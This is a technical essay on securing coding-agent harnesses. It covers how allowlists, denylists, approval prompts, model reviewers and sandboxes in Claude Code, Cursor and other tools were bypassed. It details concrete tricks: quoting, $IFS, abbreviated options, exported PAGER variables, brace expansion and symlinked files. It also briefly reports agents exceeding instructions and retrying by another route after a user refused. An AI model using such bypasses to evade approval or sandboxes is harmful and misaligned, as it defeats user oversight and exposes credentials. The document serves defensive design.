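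Beber found that an attacker could get past this check with quotation marks. He arranged them so that Claude Code accepted the whole line as text for `echo` to print, but when the line ran, the shell ended the text early and executed the next part as a separate command. He demonstrated this by opening the calculator. Cymulate gives the flaw, CVE-2025-54795, a severity score of 8.7 and says the technique worked with any approved command. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 1.0.20. Beber had used Claude to help him understand Claude Code's compressed code and to suggest test inputs.

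The larger set of flaws came from combining an allowlist with a denylist. Claude Code treated programs such as `man`, `sort` and `sed` as read-only and ran them without approval. Some of their options can change files or start other programs, so Anthropic's developers used regular expressions to exclude the options they considered dangerous. In *Pwning Claude Code in 8 Different Ways* (2026), RyotaK of the security company GMO Flatt Security describes eight ways to bypass this design.

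Four of the eight used features that the developers had overlooked. The manual viewer `man` has an option that names a program for displaying pages as HTML, and the expression blocked two other options that name a program but not this one. `sort` can start a program to compress its temporary files. `history` can add a line to the command history and then save the history to any file, including a shell start-up file. The text editor `sed` has its own small language with a one-letter command that runs text in the shell, so a list of forbidden options could not have covered it.

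Another bypass used an abbreviated option. Git accepts a shortened option if only one option begins that way, so `git status --shor` does the same as `git status --short`. Claude Code blocked an option of `git ls-remote` that names a program to run. It checked only for the full spelling, so RyotaK got past it by leaving off the last two letters.

A sixth flaw concerned `xargs`, which runs another command on a list of inputs. Claude Code was supposed to check that this other command was harmless, such as `echo` or `wc`. Its expression let a value follow any option, but some `xargs` options take no value. Claude Code treated the word after such an option as a value and checked the next word instead, while `xargs` ran the skipped word as the command.

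The last two bypasses relied on shell expansion. For the text-search program ripgrep, Claude Code accepted any search pattern that contained no spaces. The variable `$IFS` contains the characters at which the shell splits words, normally a space, a tab and a line break. A pattern could include `$IFS` and pass the check because the variable's name has no space in it. The shell then replaced the variable with those characters and split the pattern into several arguments, one of which could be an option that starts a program. The final bypass worked even with simple commands such as `echo`. Claude Code blocked the usual notation for command substitution, but RyotaK assembled the notation from variables and used a Bash feature that evaluates a variable's contents.

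Anthropic fixed all eight bypasses in Claude Code 1.0.93, under CVE-2025-66032. MITRE's *Claude Code Command Validation Bypass Allows Arbitrary Code Execution* (2025) scores the flaw at 8.7 and mentions only `$IFS` and short options. It omits that half of the bypasses needed no parsing error and worked because the denylist was incomplete.

According to RyotaK, the fix replaced the denylist with an allowlist. Overlooking an option now leads to an unnecessary prompt, whereas with the denylist it let the option run without approval. The allowlist also handles abbreviated options, which trigger a prompt because they aren't on the list.

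Checking shell commands safely takes many detailed rules. According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code asks for approval when it can't fully parse a command, when a command is longer than 10,000 characters, and when a line changes a variable such as `IFS`. It also asks about some commands with an unquoted `*`. The shell replaces the `*` with file names, so if a stranger's project contained a file called `-delete`, `find` would treat that name as an instruction to delete files.

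### Why Cursor gave up its denylist

Cursor relied more directly on a denylist. In its auto-run mode, the agent could run any command without approval unless the user had put it on the list. In July 2025, Naamneh and Gold of Backslash Security described four ways around the list in *The Denylist Delusion*, including encoding a forbidden command so that its name didn't appear in the line, running it inside a second shell, and writing it to a script and running the script.

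When Naamneh and Gold first reported these problems, Cursor replied that users could have denied more commands. Denying every shell, for example, would have stopped the encoded commands, and denying `chmod`, which marks a file as executable, would have made scripts harder to run. Naamneh and Gold then showed that no addition to the denylist could help. With `echo` on the list, Cursor still ran `"e"cho`, because the shell removes the quotation marks and the harness didn't. If the user added that spelling, another pair of quotation marks produced a new one. Every command on the list therefore had infinitely many equivalents that were not on it.

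The denylist could fail even without an attacker. In *Agent Bypasses Denylist*, a post on Cursor's forum, a user complained that the agent had started a server although `npm` was on the user's denylist. The agent had written `API_ENABLED=true npm start`, which sets a variable for the server. The model probably wrote it this way because it is an ordinary way to start a server, but the line did not begin with `npm`.

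Cursor told Naamneh and Gold that it was deprecating the denylist in version 1.3, and The Hacker News reports that an allowlist replaced it. Earlier versions already offered an optional allowlist, but it had a similar flaw. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54131* (2025) explains that an attacker could use command substitution to run a command that wasn't on the list. Version 1.3 fixed this flaw.

The new versions still didn't interpret lines exactly as the shell did. Bash and zsh perform brace expansion, which turns `echo {red,blue}` into `echo red blue`. HiddenLayer's *Allowlist Bypass in Run Terminal Tool Allows Arbitrary Code Execution* (2025) reports that, in versions from 1.3.4 until 2.0, an attacker could use this feature to hide a forbidden command inside an approved one. Cursor responded that the allowlist was "best-effort, not a security boundary" and recommended its sandbox, which was then available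 only on macOS.

### CVE-2026-22708: commands that needed no approval

Another flaw affected even users with an empty allowlist. Besides checking the list, Cursor sent each command to its own server, which checked whether the command started an executable program. Shell built-ins don't, because the shell runs them itself. One built-in, `export`, sets an environment variable for every program the shell starts afterwards. In *The Agent Security Paradox*, Lisichkin (2026) found that Cursor ran `export` and several similar built-ins without asking the user.

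Setting a variable starts no program, but it can change what a later command does. Git may display a long list through a pager, and the variable `PAGER` can name the program it uses for this:

```
export PAGER="echo hello"
git branch
```

The second line, `git branch`, normally lists a project's branches, but after the first line git may run `echo hello` instead. Cursor ran the first line without asking for approval. The user then approved `git branch`, which looked normal, or had already put git on the allowlist. An attacker could use prompt injection to make the agent set the variable to a harmful command. Lisichkin also found attacks that needed only one line, beginning with a shell built-in. One kind added text to a shell start-up file, and another ran a program while the shell expanded the line.

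Lisichkin reported the flaw on 11 August 2025. Cursor called it a "systemic issue" in September and released a fix in January 2026. MITRE's *CVE-2026-22708* (2026) lists 2.3 as the fixed version, and Lutra Security's *Cursor has a Terminal Tool Allowlist Bypass via Environment Variables* (2026) gives the flaw a severity score of 7.2. Cursor now asks for approval before running any command its server can't classify. It also published guidelines that discourage users from relying on allowlists.

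The exemption for built-ins was a mistake in the harness's rules, and the fix removed it. The effect on `git branch` is harder to prevent with rules, because a command's text doesn't show which environment variables are set. A harness can avoid this by starting each approved command in a new process with a fixed set of environment variables. However, one command's changes to those variables would then no longer carry over to the next, and some development tasks depend on those changes.

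### Two interpretations of one line

Most of these flaws occur because the harness interprets a command line one way to decide whether it is safe, then passes the original text to a shell that interprets it another way. Copilot's patch tool had the same fault when it read each patch with two pieces of code. The fault is harder to fix in shell commands because the harness's developers wrote only one of the two interpreters. Bash, zsh and PowerShell also differ, so a check written for one may fail when the user's terminal runs another.

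Adversa AI's *GuardFall* tested eleven open-source agents in June 2026 and found a way to run dangerous commands in ten of them. Some had no check once the user switched on automatic execution, and others relied on a sandbox that the user could turn off. Agents that compared a command's raw text with a list of patterns let nearly every test case through, and longer lists did no better. Two agents that split the command into words before checking it let far fewer through. The attacks also needed a model that would write the command. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Adversa AI used throughout, refused direct requests but complied when the same command was part of a routine-looking task.

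The eleventh agent, Continue, parses each line by splitting it into words and removing the quotation marks, as the shell does. It extracts any command substitution and checks the inner command. It requires approval if the line contains a variable, because it can't predict the value, or if the line passes its output to a shell or to a language interpreter such as Python. It blocks some destructive commands regardless of the user's settings. None of Adversa AI's 21 disguised commands ran without permission, although the company says that certain nested commands and many unusual options could still get past the check.

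This strictness means users must approve some commands that are usually harmless, such as those that mention `$HOME`, the user's home folder. The terminal version of Continue has an automatic mode that skips these approval requests. With it switched on, 18 of 24 test commands ran or would have run, and the check stopped only those on the list of blocked commands.

A harness can avoid having to predict what a shell will do by running automatically approved commands without one. The sketch below handles `ls`, which lists files, and `wc`, which counts lines and words. `ask_user` shows the command line to the user and runs it in a shell only if the user agrees. `CLEAN_ENV` is a fixed set of environment variables.

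```python
PROGRAMS = {"ls": "/bin/ls", "wc": "/usr/bin/wc"}
OPTIONS = {"ls": {"-l", "-a"}, "wc": {"-l", "-w"}}

def run_or_ask(line):
    if not re.fullmatch(r"[a-z][A-Za-z0-9 ._/-]*", line):
        return ask_user(line)
    name, *args = line.split()
    if name not in PROGRAMS:
        return ask_user(line)
    if any(a.startswith("-") and a not in OPTIONS[name] for a in args):
        return ask_user(line)
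    return subprocess.run([PROGRAMS[name], *args], env=CLEAN_ENV)
```

The first test accepts only letters, digits, spaces and four punctuation marks, so any line with a semicolon, a quotation mark or a dollar sign needs the user's approval. This way the function doesn't have to parse shell syntax. The next two tests look up the program and its options. The last line starts the program from an argument list, so no shell interprets the text again. For example, `wc -l README.md` runs immediately, but the function asks the user before running `wc -l README.md; echo hello`.

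The function also requires approval for `ls -la`, a common way to write `ls -l -a`, because the combined form isn't on the list. A designer can add such forms one at a time. The harness still has to apply its file rules to the paths in the line, since `wc` can open any file the user can.

### Whether any list can work

Lisichkin recommends isolation for the Cursor flaw, as he does for Antigravity's, and would abandon allowlists altogether. He argues that a web form can reject code because nobody needs to type code into it, but a coding agent's normal input is code, so there is no clear line between what to accept and what to refuse.

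The evidence on denylists supports him. Chen and Lin collected 1,709 command denylists from projects on GitHub and tested them with a program called ShellSieve. The program has a language model suggest commands that might have the same effect as a forbidden one, runs each suggestion in a sandbox and checks the result. To test whether a command can reveal a file, ShellSieve puts a random marker in the file and looks for the marker in the output. One project tried to protect its files of secret settings by forbidding six commands that display text, including `cat` and `grep`, but did not forbid `diff`, which compares two files and prints the lines that differ.

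Depending on the operation, between 69.0 and 98.6 per cent of the lists that blocked one command for it left another unblocked that could do the same thing. Completing a list would have required 217 more commands on average. Chen and Lin inferred what each author wanted to prevent from the commands on the list, and some authors may only have wanted to stop a common accident. But their method assumes that the harness matches its rules perfectly, so these figures exclude bypasses like the quotation marks that defeated Cursor's list.

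Vendors' own lists have gaps too. In one mode, Claude Code's reviewing model checks commands that can run arbitrary code, even if the user has allowlisted them. Chen and Lin found that the list of such commands omitted a text-processing utility that can start a shell and comes with almost every Linux system. They reported the omission to Anthropic.

Allowlists have a different weakness. Many of the programs developers use most exist to run other code. Python runs any script, `make` runs the commands in a project's Makefile, and `npm test` runs whatever the project defines as its tests. An agent that can edit the project can change what these commands do without changing their text. In one of Adversa AI's tests, an agent read a project's Makefile and then ran `make test`, as a developer might. The Makefile defined that command to delete the user's cloud credentials. Even a perfect parser would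 have missed the danger, because the command's text contained only the program `make` and the argument `test`.

Users can also approve more than they intend. Anthropic warns that a rule permitting every git command also permits an option that makes git run a program the caller chooses. A rule permitting a tool that runs other commands inside a prepared environment permits every command run through it.

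These weaknesses are a good reason to avoid long allowlists, but not short ones. A command such as `wc -l` can't start another program, and a harness can check it completely. If an agent spends much of its time listing, counting and searching, even a short list removes many approval prompts. Omitting a safe command from an allowlist only interrupts the user briefly, whereas omitting a dangerous one from a denylist may expose their credentials. Cursor's built-ins ran even when the allowlist was empty, so that flaw is weak evidence about whether a short list can work.

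However, a short list of allowed commands can't protect against the commands that matter most to a developer, such as running tests. An agent that has to ask before every test run isn't very useful, but tests can contain any code, so an agent that can run them without approval can run anything. Lisichkin is right that protection for these commands has to come from limits on the running program. A list also can't make reading files harmless. If the agent can display any file without approval, a secret can enter the conversation, and an attacker then needs only one way to send it out.

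### Comparing the options

| Option | What it stops | What can get past it | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denylist | The usual form of a forbidden command | Other spellings, other programs and scripts | Little at first, but the list is never complete and may give users false confidence |
| Allowlist | Programs that nobody has approved | Dangerous uses of approved programs | A question about everything else |
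| Full parsing | Second commands and disguised names | Programs whose job is to run code, and any remaining difference from the shell | Much work for each shell, and questions about harmless lines |
| Structured tools in place of a shell | Extra commands and shell expansion | Values that a program reads as options, if the harness doesn't check them | A separate tool to build and maintain for each task |
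| Free commands in a sandbox | Effects outside the sandbox's limits, however the command is worded | Damage to the project and misuse of anything the sandbox can reach | Set-up work, and failures when a task needs the network or credentials |

A denylist is still useful against accidents. Course slides from UT Austin describe it as a guardrail that doesn't restrain a determined program. The harness should at least split the command line and remove variable assignments before matching denylist rules, as Claude Code now does. That would have stopped the unwanted server in the forum post. Parsing makes both kinds of list more reliable, so designers should use it with a list, not instead of one.

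Structured tools work best for tasks that an agent performs constantly and that need only a few parameters, such as downloading a web page. To permit downloads only from GitHub, a user could write a rule for the download program `curl` that requires a GitHub address. Anthropic calls such rules fragile because they miss other ways of writing the same download, such as putting an option before the address or using a short address on another site that redirects to GitHub. A download tool whose only parameter is the address lets the harness check the site's name directly. The user must also block `curl` and similar programs, or the agent can use them instead. Even then, a rule against `curl` doesn't match when the agent starts the program by its full path.

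A sensible design for most agents is to provide native tools for reading, searching and editing, and to run all other commands in a sandbox without asking. The harness then needs the user's approval only for commands that have to run outside the sandbox, such as publishing a package. A short allowlist with strict parsing can eliminate some of those approval requests. If no sandbox is available, the harness should ask before running tests or scripts in a project that the user hasn't reviewed.

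Organisations may want to keep some deny rules in addition to the sandbox. The University of Vermont explains in its guide to Claude Code that the operating system applies the sandbox's limits to a shell command and every program it starts, but not to Claude Code's built-in tool for reading files. Permission rules do cover that tool. Users also can't override a deny rule set by an administrator, though they can widen the sandbox's file access in their own settings.

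## Asking the user for approval

Rules can't settle every case, so the harness refers some actions to the user. Its approval prompt is useful only if it comes before the action, accurately describes what the action will do, and appears rarely enough that the user still reads it. In 2026, researchers found products that asked too late or showed the wrong file, and figures from Anthropic suggest that many users approve almost everything without looking closely.

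### GhostApproval: an edit that changed another file

Developers use symbolic links for ordinary purposes, such as sharing one settings file among several projects. These commands show how a link redirects a write:

```
echo "Shopping list" > ~/notes.txt
ln -s ~/notes.txt settings.json
echo "milk" >> settings.json
```

The second line creates a link called `settings.json` that points to `notes.txt`. The third line mentions only `settings.json`, but it adds "milk" to `notes.txt`. Git stores links along with a project's other files, so a developer who clones a repository on macOS or Linux gets its links too.

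Wiz's *GhostApproval*, published on 8 July 2026, describes using such a link against six coding agents. The test repository contained a link named `project_settings.json`, which looked like a settings file but pointed to a file in the user's home folder. The set-up instructions in the README included adding a line to the settings file. When the user told the agent to set up the workspace, the agent made the edit, and the operating system wrote the line to the file in the home folder.

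In one version, the target was the list of keys that can log in to the computer through SSH, a standard system for remote access, and the new line was an attacker's key. According to The Hacker News' *GhostApproval Symlink Flaws Could Let Malicious Repos Run Code* (2026), the attacker could use the key only if the machine ran an SSH service they could reach. In another version, the target was a shell start-up file, and the shell would run the new line in the next terminal. This version did not require a reachable SSH service. The Hacker News found no sign that anyone had used GhostApproval in a real attack.

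The products differed in what they showed the user and when they changed the file. The last column gives the position in mid-November 2026.

| Product | What the user saw | When the file changed | Repair status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | An Undo option | Before the user could respond | Fixed in language server 1.69.0 |
| Antigravity | A permission dialog with the link's path | After approval | Fixed on 22 May 2026 |
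| Augment | No question | Without approval | Acknowledged, no known fix |
| Claude Code | A question with the link's name | After approval | Report rejected; the terminal version now shows the target, but the VS Code extension reportedly doesn't |
| Cursor | The proposed change, with the link's path | After approval, according to Wiz | Fixed in version 3.0 |
| Windsurf | Accept and Reject buttons | Before the buttons appeared | Acknowledged, no known fix |

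In Amazon Q and Windsurf, the user could only undo a change after the agent had made it. By then, an attacker might have logged in with the new key, or a new terminal might have run the new line. Augment also followed links when it read files. In Wiz's test, it read a fake cloud key from outside the project and displayed it in the chat without asking the user.

In Wiz's account of Cursor's flaw, the file changed after the user clicked Accept, but MITRE's *CVE-2026-50549* (2026) describes a write without any approval. Before writing, Cursor resolved the canonical path to check that the file was inside the workspace. If it couldn't resolve the path, it used the original one and wrote the file anyway. An attacker could cause this failure, for example with a link to a file that didn't exist yet. Both accounts may be correct, because Cursor's advisory credits both Wiz and a second team, Cato AI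 Labs.

A harness should refuse a write if it can't resolve the path. Many library functions report that a file doesn't exist both when the file is new and when the path is a link to a missing file, so the harness should check whether the path itself is a link before treating the file as new.

### The prompt left out what the model had noticed

Wiz identifies two weaknesses in GhostApproval. The first is CWE-61, in which a program follows a symbolic link without checking where it leads. This allowed the edit to leave the workspace. The second is CWE-451, in which a user interface misrepresents critical information. An accurate prompt would still have given the user a chance to stop the edit, but the prompt showed the link's name instead of its target.

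In some runs, the model identified the real target. Claude Code's model wrote in its reasoning, "I can see that project_settings.json is actually a zsh configuration file" (zsh is the standard shell on macOS). The approval prompt then read, "Make this edit to project_settings.json?" The models in Amazon Q and Augment also identified the link's target, and both agents wrote to it without asking for approval.

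The mismatch in Claude Code probably arose because a harness normally builds the approval prompt from the tool call, which in this case contained the link's path. The model's reasoning is separate text that the harness doesn't need in order to carry out the edit.

The harness can use the operating system to find where the link leads and show the result in the approval prompt, regardless of what the model has written. This is safer than copying the model's remarks into the prompt, because the model may not notice a link, and a model following an attacker's instructions may describe a dangerous edit as routine.

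A harness should resolve links in shell commands as well as in its own editing tool before asking for approval. Adversa AI's *SymJack* (May 2026) reported a related weakness in six terminal agents, including Codex, Copilot CLI and Grok Build. Their prompts showed the command as the model had written it, even if a path in it was a link. Adversa AI recommends applying the same checks to shell commands that copy, move or write files as to the editing tool.

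### The dispute over consent

Wiz reported its finding to Anthropic on 14 February 2026. Anthropic replied the next day that the scenario was outside its threat model, because the user had confirmed at start-up that they trusted the folder and had then approved the edit. Wiz answered that consent requires accurate information. A user who sees `project_settings.json` in the prompt can't make a meaningful decision about a change to their login keys.

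Anthropic does treat some link problems as vulnerabilities. GCVE's *CVE-2026-25724* (2026) describes a flaw that let Claude Code read a file through a link although the user had explicitly denied access to that file. Anthropic had fixed a similar flaw a few months earlier, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-59829* (2025). In both cases Claude Code failed to enforce the user's refusal, whereas in GhostApproval the user had given approval. Treating these cases differently is consistent if approving a link's name also counts as approving its target.

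That assumption is hard to defend, because the user approved an edit to one file and the agent changed another. Trusting the folder doesn't amount to approving that change either, since a link can arrive later in a colleague's update. Anthropic's position is more convincing as a warning about the limits of a better approval prompt, because if a user trusts a hostile project and lets the agent run its tests, those tests can do more damage than a redirected edit.

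Wiz also points out that Amazon, Cursor and Google fixed the flaw. But Google declined Adversa AI's report about Gemini CLI and Antigravity's terminal version because the user had approved the command, and OpenAI rejected the report about Codex for the same reason.

Wiz and Anthropic also disagree about when Claude Code began warning users. When Wiz published its report, it noted that recent versions, from 2.1.173, resolve links and warn the user. Anthropic said on 7 July that an internal review had led it to add the warning to its editing prompt in version 2.1.32, released on 5 February, nine days before Wiz's report. Yet Wiz lists version 2.1.42 for its finding, a later release that should have included the warning. Either the warning didn't appear in Wiz's scenario, or one of the version numbers is wrong.

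The problem has since come up again in Claude Code's VS Code extension. *클로드 코드 VS코드 확장, 승인 창에 심볼릭 링크 목적지 안 보여줘* (송, 2026), an article on the Korean news site Wikitree, reports that a researcher found version 2.1.322 still showed the symbolic link's path, while the terminal version showed its target. The researcher says that Anthropic closed the report as informative and replied that the prompt itself was a sufficient safeguard and that the details in it were not part of the security control. The researcher asked why Claude Code requests approval for links at all if trusting a folder covers every link inside it. It is a good question, since users have only the details in the prompt to base their decision on. Until the extension changes, users can check where a path leads by running `realpath` in a terminal, followed by the path from the prompt.

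Vendors have cited the trust dialog when declining other reports too. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) describes flaws in the browsers inside several coding tools. Anthropic and Microsoft declined Forever Security's reports because the user would already have trusted the project. Gal Weizman, a researcher at Forever, replied that these tools are unusable in an untrusted project, "so everyone just hits 'Trust'".

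### How closely users read prompts

Even an accurate prompt doesn't help if the user approves it without reading it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) says users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. The company's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93 per cent. These rates don't prove carelessness, since most of the commands were probably safe and a careful user would have approved them too.

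Anthropic also reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents before it starts a task. This may mean that people pay more attention when they are asked rarely and about something they care about. But a developer can reject a plan because they want a different design, so the figure is weak evidence of how well people spot danger.

Anthropic gathered more direct evidence in an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. About 17 per cent refused when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5 per cent did after 50 or more prompts.

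Anthropic published these figures to support a feature that replaces such prompts. The testers also worked in a test environment where a bad decision couldn't damage their own files, so they may have been less careful than at work. The low rate early in the session is still striking, because they hadn't had time to tire.

Many users avoid the prompts. Anthropic says that 62 per cent have either turned off all permission checks at some point or told Claude Code not to ask again about a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

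*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents harming users' files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had let actions run automatically, and in 31 the approval prompt didn't make the effect clear. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. The sample includes only cases that ended badly, so it can't show how often automatic approval causes harm.

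Interviewing or watching users may reveal why they approve actions, which approval rates alone don't show. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which studied how software practitioners make these decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, habit or pressure to deliver, rather than growing trust. A harness that learns from past approvals could therefore treat a tired user's approvals as preferences.

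Asking more often can even make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this result with a model of reviewers who tire, not with a study of people. The rates from Anthropic's experiment can illustrate it. Suppose agents attempt 100 dangerous commands during long sessions. If a harness asks about every command, its users grow tired and refuse about 5 of the 100. A second harness asks so rarely that users stay as alert as at the start, but its rules overlook 10 of the dangerous commands. Its users refuse 17 per cent of the other 90, or about 15. The second harness therefore stops about three times as many dangerous commands as the first, although about 85 still run.

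### Letting a model approve actions

Anthropic's answer is Claude Code's "auto mode", in which a model reviews most actions. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans have started in this mode unless the user or an administrator has chosen another default.

Claude Code's auto mode checks what the agent reads and what it does. A probe scans the results of tool calls and adds a warning to the conversation if the text looks like prompt injection. Before an action runs, a classifier judges whether the user authorised it. The classifier receives the user's messages and the tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's explanations, so most of an attacker's text never reaches it and the agent can't argue for its own action. A quick filter clears most actions, and the classifier reasons at greater length about the rest. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty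 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Some actions skip the classifier, including edits to files inside the project. This makes resolving links even more important, because if the harness treated a link as an ordinary project file, neither a person nor a model would review the write.

Anthropic tested an early version of the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls from its own employees, and it wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of the harmless ones. It also missed 17 per cent (about nine) of 52 real actions in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. With so few cases, the true rate could be much higher or lower. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For instance, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's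 history on the server.

In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands that the testers had seen. It blocked 800 commands that a tester approved and let through 6 that a tester refused. However, these commands were meant to be obviously dangerous. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which automated reviewers missed some actions that went beyond deliberately ambiguous requests.

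Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test resistance to prompt injection. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 per cent succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's equivalent mode. But the Claude models resisted nearly every attack even with all permission checks off, when the average success rate was 0.09 per cent, so the test provides little evidence of what the classifier adds. OpenAI has also updated its reviewer since the test.

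Model-based approval can fail against a convincing attack. In July 2026 the AI Now Institute showed that the automatic reviewers in Claude Code and Codex could mistake a malicious project for a safe one, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*.

Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who actually reviews every action, and it still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to production systems. The evidence supports using a model to review the routine actions that people stop reading about. The harness can then prompt the user only about the few actions with serious consequences.

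### What a good prompt contains

Suppose Ana's project `shop` contains a link called `project_settings.json` that leads to her shell start-up file, and the agent tries to add a harmless line to it. A bad prompt shows only what the model requested:

```
Make this edit to project_settings.json?

[Yes]   [No]
```

A good prompt describes the effect:

```
Allow a change outside the project "shop"?

File:    /Users/ana/.zshrc
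Link:    project_settings.json (in the project)
Change:  add the line  echo "hello"
Effect:  every new terminal will run this line
Undo:    by hand only, because the project's git
         history does not include this file

[Don't allow]   [Allow once]
```

The harness can produce this text without using the model. It gets the canonical path from the operating system, the change from the parsed edit, and the effect from its list of execution-sensitive files.

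The heading starts with the unusual fact that the file is outside the project, because a hurried user may read nothing else. The placement of other details matters too. When Adversa AI tested version 2.1.129 of Claude Code with a link to an SSH key, the prompt showed the folder's name only in the option to always allow access, where a user who chose the ordinary "Yes" could easily miss it.

The approval prompt should show the whole change or command, because an attacker can hide the end of a long one, as happened with the padded Gemini CLI command. The prompt should also be brief, because, as *Let the Agent Do It?* notes, more information doesn't always make oversight easier. For a long edit, the prompt can show a summary with the full text directly below.

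Pressing Enter in an approval prompt shouldn't approve a dangerous action. In a flaw that Cursor patched on 1 October 2026, a web page led the agent to request a harmful command, and the user could approve it with a single keypress, according to Help Net Security. "Allow once" should be separate from any option that covers the rest of the session, and the wider option should state exactly what it permits. Neither the prompt's text nor its buttons should recommend an answer.

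Sometimes the harness can't work out what a command will do. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on one line. A user who sees only `python3 setup.py` has almost no basis for judging it. It would be more honest to tell the user that the command runs a script from the project, that the script can do anything the user's account can do, and whether the agent has changed the script during the session. If a sandbox is available, the harness can offer to run the script there.

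The harness also has to remember a refusal. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents are designed to look for another way after the user denies a request. If Ana refuses the change to `.zshrc`, the agent may try to make the same change with a shell command. The harness should apply her refusal to the file, whichever tool the agent uses next.

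## Limiting what a compromised agent can reach

Some user will eventually approve a harmful command, and some tool will have an undiscovered flaw. Designers should therefore assume that an attacker's code will run at some point, and ask what it could read, write and contact. Without a sandbox, that code can do whatever the developer can.

Limits on file access and network access depend on each other. Anthropic points out that if a sandbox restricts only files, an attacker's code can send out SSH keys it has read. If the sandbox restricts only the network, the code can regain network access later by changing files that other programs run.

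### How operating systems enforce the limits

The harness sandboxes a command by having the operating system start it with fewer rights than the developer has. The same limits apply to every program the command starts.

On macOS, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all use Seatbelt, a framework built into the system. The harness writes a profile, a list of rules such as "deny writes to any `.vscode` folder", and macOS applies it to the command. Apple deprecated this way of using Seatbelt years ago, but *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Haugland, 2026) explains that Cursor found the alternatives worse. Containers would have run only Linux programs, and virtual machines started too slowly and used too much memory.

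On Linux, Claude Code and Codex use bubblewrap, a program that gives a command its own view of the file system, where most folders can be read-only. Cursor uses Landlock, a kernel feature that restricts access to files, together with seccomp, which blocks dangerous requests to the kernel.

Windows has no ready-made equivalent that suits coding agents. Claude Code and Cursor can sandbox commands there only inside WSL2, the Linux environment that runs within Windows. OpenAI built its own sandbox for Codex. Wiesen, in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, describes how the first version enforced limits on writes by creating a special identity for the sandbox and giving it write access only to chosen folders. It did not enforce limits on network access, because firewall rules need administrator rights, which OpenAI wanted to avoid asking for. The harness instead set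 environment variables that directed programs to a dead network address, but programs could ignore them.

Many programs read those variables, but any program can ignore them and open its own connection. Wiesen calls this protection "advisory" and says it wasn't designed to withstand hostile code. The current version asks for administrator rights once, during set-up. It creates a separate Windows user for offline commands, and a firewall rule blocks all outbound traffic from that user.

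### File rules

By default, a sandboxed command can usually read almost every file on the machine but write only to the workspace and a temporary folder. This stops an attacker's script from changing a shell start-up file in the home folder, but not from reading a cloud key there. Claude Code has no built-in list of credential files to hide, so users have to name the files themselves or turn on a setting that blocks reading outside the working folders. Codex users can also make chosen files unreadable.

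Some files in the workspace also need to be write-protected, because git hooks and other files that can trigger code execution would later run outside the sandbox. For this reason, Zed, an editor with a built-in agent, doesn't let its agent even request write access to `.git`. Codex makes the whole `.git` folder read-only, so sandboxed commands can't make commits. Claude Code protects only the hooks and the configuration file in `.git`, so commits still work. It also blocks the creation of files that would turn the workspace into a bare repository, the arrangement behind the Copilot CLI flaw.

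### Network rules

A sandbox can block the network completely, as Codex does by default. But developers often need to download packages, so most harnesses can permit particular sites. Claude Code does this with a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that makes connections on a command's behalf. On Linux, the sandboxed command has no network connection of its own, so it can only reach the network through the proxy. The proxy checks the name of the requested site against a list of permitted sites, which starts empty. If the site isn't listed, Claude Code normally asks the user or, in auto mode, has the classifier decide.

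By default, the proxy can read the site's name but not the encrypted contents of the connection. Anthropic warns that permitting a broad site such as `github.com` can let data out, since an attacker can have an account there too. Code in the sandbox may also be able to use domain fronting, which means naming a permitted site while reaching a different one behind the same network provider. A proxy that decrypts and inspects traffic can catch this but takes more work to set up.

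The owner of a permitted domain name can also point it at a forbidden numerical address, such as one on the developer's own machine or that of the internal service that gives cloud machines their credentials. Claude Code's proxy looks up the address for each name and refuses local addresses like these. Codex's optional proxy has a similar check. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* cautions that its check reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because the name may resolve to a different address by the time the connection opens. The same gap between check and use affects file paths.

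The two Codex settings are easy to confuse. One permits network access, and the other turns on the proxy that restricts it. A user who enables only the first gives sandboxed commands unrestricted access to the internet.

### What the products do by default

The products differ most in whether their sandbox is on by default and what happens if it can't start. The table gives the defaults vendors documented in 2026, including those in Cursor's *Terminal* and Kilo's *Sandboxing*. Kilo is an agent that runs in VS Code and elsewhere.

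| Product | Sandbox on by default | Network access for sandboxed commands | If the sandbox can't start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No sites until the user or a reviewing model permits them | Runs commands without it, unless a setting forbids this |
| Codex | Yes | None | On Linux, warns at start-up if a required component is missing |
| Cursor | Yes | Either none or a built-in list of sites, as explained below | On an unsupported Linux kernel, asks before running commands |
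| Kilo | No | None | Refuses to run the affected tool |

Cursor's documentation describes network access as blocked by default, but the default mode it describes allows access to sites on Cursor's own list. That list includes `github.com` and addresses under `googleapis.com`, where anyone can rent storage. A team that relies on the network block should therefore choose the mode that allows only sites on the team's list.

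Kilo's refusal is the safest response to a missing sandbox. Users may have turned off approval prompts because they were relying on the sandbox, so running the command anyway could leave them with neither protection. GitHub follows the same principle in Copilot's local sandbox on Windows, where a command fails if the system can't guarantee that access to a forbidden folder is blocked.

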